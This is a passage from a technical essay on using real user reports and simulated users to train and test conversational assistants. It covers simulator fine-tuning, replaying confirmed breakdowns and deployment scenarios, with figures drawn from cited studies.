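5. Have reviewers who don't know which model they are reading count the confirmed breakdowns, including types that nobody had reported before training.
6. Repeat with a budget ten times as large. Simulation costs a lot to set up and little to extend, so the winner may change.

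The obstacle is the number of conversations needed. The formula used earlier for live tests gives about 22,700 conversations per model to distinguish a breakdown rate of 18% from one of 17%, or 113,500 for all five models.

### How the two sources differ

| | Real reports | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Someone has to check each report | High at first, then about a cent per conversation |
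| Speed | Depends on how many people use the product | About three days per run for Suh and colleagues |
| Rare failures | Can reveal a failure nobody expected | Can repeat a known failure thousands of times |
| Risk to users | Users suffer the failure first | None in training, but bad habits may reach users later |
| Privacy | Requires transcripts | Role-play needs no logs, fine-tuning does |
| Untried replies | Shows reactions only to replies the assistant gave | Can continue from any reply |
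| The user's goal | The user knows it | The developer or a model writes it |

Reports are a slow way to study a rare failure. If a failure occurs in one conversation in 10,000 and users report 5% of cases, a product with 1,000 conversations a day will receive about one report every 200 days. That report may still be very useful, because the team can use it to decide what to simulate.

A log also can't show what would have happened if the assistant had replied differently. For example, it doesn't contain the workshop user's answer to "How many people are coming?" because the assistant never asked. A team can let the live assistant experiment, but then its bad guesses affect real users. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2011) describes NJFun, a phone-based system that explored its options at random with human users, and identifies balancing exploration against those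 users' experience as one of the main difficulties. A team can safely try any reply on a simulated user, provided that the simulated user reacts believably.

Simulation protects privacy only if the simulator hasn't learned from private conversations. In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built 7,275 profiles of WildChat users to make simulated users more realistic. The profiles quote the users' own messages and include guesses at details such as age, education and gender. Among users who had stated such details, 64% of the guesses were right. A company that did this with its customers would hold a sensitive new file on each of them, and about a third of the guesses could be wrong. Consent to use a conversation for training doesn't obviously cover creating such a file.

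To get the goal, Suh and colleagues had a model summarise each WildChat conversation in a sentence or so. The summary can contain only what the user had said by the end of the conversation. If the workshop user had left after turn 5, the summary would mention a budget for a workshop but not the 12 colleagues or the €1,500.

### Fine-tuning the simulator on real messages

The simplest way to combine the two sources is to let real users teach the simulator. Suh and colleagues followed a recipe from *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which introduced language models trained to play the user:

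1. Clean the logs. The team removed duplicates, conversations in other languages and openings that many people had copied and pasted. This cut 837,989 WildChat conversations to 301,396.
2. Have a model summarise what the user wanted in each conversation.
3. Put all of one person's conversations in either the training set or the test set, never both.
4. Train a model to write the user's messages, given the summary and the conversation so far. It also learns a signal for ending the conversation.
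5. Freeze the simulator and train the assistant with it.

In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua explain why their team, which built the simulator HumanLM, gave up on the cheaper option of having a model invent users' messages. They trained one simulator on 10,000 invented responses and another on about 10,000 real ones, using the same algorithm and computing power. The training score, which measured similarity to the target response, rose steadily on the invented data but barely moved on the real data.

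Synthetic responses were easy to match because they resembled each other. Given a Reddit post asking whether social media and politics were ruining readers' lives, a model agreed or disagreed for much the same reasons each time. Real people also mocked the poster, or explained how the site's voting system distorts what users see. The flat score is a good reason to distrust progress measured only on synthetic data. It doesn't prove that real data trains a better simulator, because people react so differently that any particular comment is hard to match. Wu and Khatua suggested using a few real examples to generate more varied synthetic ones, but had not tested this.

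Complaints in the logs can make the simulator even more useful. Naous and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro label 238,636 user messages from WildChat with a satisfaction rating, a reaction and a short reason, and found criticism in 14%. They trained their simulator to produce such a label before each message and used its ratings as the reward for training the assistant. This removed the need for a separate judge and used less than half the computation. The resulting assistant met 41.4% of WildBench requirements, slightly more than one trained with a judge. However, the labels are a model's guesses at what users thought, and any systematic mistake in them carries over into the reward.

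A simulator trained on old logs also learns only how people react to old assistants. If the workshop assistant starts asking for headcounts, the logs may contain few examples of how users answer. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) identifies a related fault in simulators trained on labels written after a conversation ended. These labels reveal what happened later in the conversation, so the simulator can stop following its instructions when the assistant changes. For example, a simulator trained with the label "this user complains about the total" might complain even when the total is correct. The remedy is to collect new conversations with the new assistant and retrain the simulator on them.

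### Starting simulations from reported breakdowns

A team can also use one confirmed report to generate many practice conversations. For the workshop, the steps would be:

1. Keep the real conversation up to the user's question at turn 2.
2. Tell the simulated user about the 12 colleagues and the €1,500, and that she hasn't mentioned either. Leave out the finished €1,190 budget, which she didn't have.
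3. Show the simulator a few of her messages, if she has agreed to this, so that it copies how she writes.
4. Run the old assistant from turn 2 several times. The breakdown should recur. If the simulated user keeps volunteering the headcount, the set-up is wrong.
5. Write variants, such as hiring a coach for an unstated number of passengers. Include some in which the user has already given the number.
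6. Train the new assistant on the variants, then test it on real breakdowns that played no part in them.

Suh and colleagues propose starting a simulation from every turn of a real conversation and running each one for only a few turns, so that the simulator has less time to drift. They haven't tested this, and they point out that if the simulation is too short, it will end before the benefit of asking a question appears. For the workshop budget, the simulation would have to run until the total appears at turn 5, unless the judge knows the right budget.

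For step 3, *RealUserSim* offers a tested format. GPT-4o reads a user's past conversations and writes up to 15 commands, each with quotations. One command, to ask for more options when unsatisfied, includes the example "share 10 more". The quotations show the simulator how strongly to act on each command. Without them, instructions about mood can produce caricature. When the models were told they were extremely distraught, Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions such as "\*sobbing\*", while GPT-4o just said it was really upset. A team should therefore quote the workshop user's complaint instead of telling the simulator to be annoyed.

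In 600 comparisons with real conversations, giving simulated users profiles raised the share of matching traits from 24.2% to 45.3%. One of the five traits, technical knowledge, matched 93% of the time with or without a profile. The average for the other four rose from about 7% to 33%, which is a large improvement, but they still failed to match about two-thirds of the time.

A simulated user with a realistic style can make an agent fail more often without making its failures more realistic. When Zhu and colleagues gave profiles to six simulators on τ-bench, the agent's success rate fell by an average of 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on shopping tasks. They take this as evidence of realistic difficulty, but in one of their examples, a terse simulated customer left out which bookings to cancel, and the agent cancelled four instead of two. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) later tried the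 profiles with a small simulator, Llama 3.1 8B. Agents succeeded 61% of the time with people, 40% with the plain simulator and 18–26% with the profiled one. Users were at fault in about half of the failures with the profiled simulator and 21% of those with people.

*UXBench Pro* (2026) tests simulators more directly. In 150 real sessions, a simulator takes over from the user at a set point, and the benchmark compares what it does next with what the user did. It scores feedback, meaning and style separately, because a simulator can sound right and still react wrongly. A team could run the same test on its confirmed breakdowns. If the real user complained at turn 6, the team would check whether the simulated user also complains then, and about the same thing.

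The whole procedure is untested as a way of training assistants, but parts of it exist. SWE-Together, a benchmark described in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), rebuilds real programming sessions with a simulated developer who keeps the original task but adapts the feedback to the new agent. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) derived 13 kinds of difficult behaviour from the private notes that Jin and colleagues had collected, such as hiding a requirement, gradually asking for more and refusing to clarify. They then trained a simulator to show these behaviours in customer-support conversations. Agents trained with this simulator averaged 29.5 across eight environments, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The simulator-trained agents also did better with each of nine unfamiliar users, but all nine were simulators. The simulator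 had also been trained on much other material, so the 13 behaviours may explain only part of the gain.

### Using real reports to test simulated training

The third combination keeps reports out of training and uses them as the exam. It has four steps:

1. Train the assistant with one simulator and test it with others.
2. Replay confirmed breakdowns that the simulator's builders haven't seen.
3. Release the assistant to a small random group and compare confirmed breakdowns with those of the old version.
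4. Add any new kind of breakdown to the simulator, and keep some examples back for the next test.

The first step takes few resources and identifies assistants that have only adapted to their training partner. When Suh and colleagues tested with the role-playing simulator, the assistant trained with role-play scored 88.5 out of 100 and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7. With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, they scored 72.9 and 82.5. The difference that people noticed appeared only in the second test.

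Testing with a simulator can't replace the other steps. Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, distinguish simulators for training, which need to behave like real users, from simulators for testing, which need to predict how well an agent will do with real users. They found several cases where the simulator that was better at one was worse at the other. A simulator used for testing can also leave out the same thing as the one used in training, such as users who notice a problem four turns late.

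### Three invented cases

How much a team can learn from reports depends first on traffic. The figures below assume that 20% of conversations break down, that users report 5% of those, and that a live test needs 12,000 conversations.

| | New product | Support agent | Specialist tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations per week | 0 | 140,000 | 200 |
| Breakdowns per week | 0 | 28,000 | 40 |
| True reports per week | 0 | 1,400 | 2 |
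| Time to collect a live test | | Less than a day | 60 weeks |

**A new product without users.** The workshop planner hasn't launched yet, so the team has to start with simulation. It should use a simulator that someone else has fine-tuned on public conversations, give each simulated user a few facts to hold back, and reward the assistant for the right final plan. Before launch, it can pay 50 people $10 each to plan an event of their own. At a 20% breakdown rate, the $500 would yield about ten real breakdowns, too few to measure a rate but enough to see whether the simulator produces the same kinds of breakdown. M R and colleagues worked in this order, training their assistant to question simulated users and then testing it with people. Simulated users give far more positive feedback than real ones, according to *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), so a lack of complaints in simulation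 is no reason to launch. After launch, reported breakdowns should replace the invented cases.

**For a support agent with many users**, real reports should come first. If users wrongly report 0.5% of good conversations, the team gets 560 false reports a week on top of the 1,400 true ones. Checking all 1,960 would take about 330 hours, so reviewers should check a random sample and every report of serious harm. Simulation is useful for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, such as a refund to the wrong person. Suh and colleagues doubt that a simulator trained on WildChat would suit this kind of work, in which customers answer diagnostic questions and follow long task instructions, but the company can train one on its own logs with customers' permission. A live test would get enough conversations within a day, but it should run for at least a week because people who write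 on a Sunday may have different problems from those who write on weekdays.

**A specialist tool with few expert users.** Suppose 40 structural engineers each use an assistant five times a week. Two reports a week are too few to train on, and a general simulator lacks the knowledge to predict what an engineer would object to. Even in ordinary technology conversations, *RealUserSim* profiles lowered the match on technical knowledge from 99% to 89% because they made some users sound too expert. The team should ask the engineers directly and pay them for their time.

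A conversational agent doesn't have to ask for feedback after every conversation. In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016), a spoken dialogue system asked for a rating in 454 of 2,550 conversations and relied on a model's prediction in the rest. It performed significantly better than a system that learned from users' ratings alone, probably because it handled mistaken ratings better. That system had far fewer choices to learn than a language model does, but asking selectively makes sense wherever experts' time is scarce.

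The team can then turn each confirmed breakdown into a dozen simulated variants, with an engineer checking the technical facts in every one. A live test would take more than a year, so the team has to rely on replaying old breakdowns and on engineers comparing replies without knowing which model wrote them.
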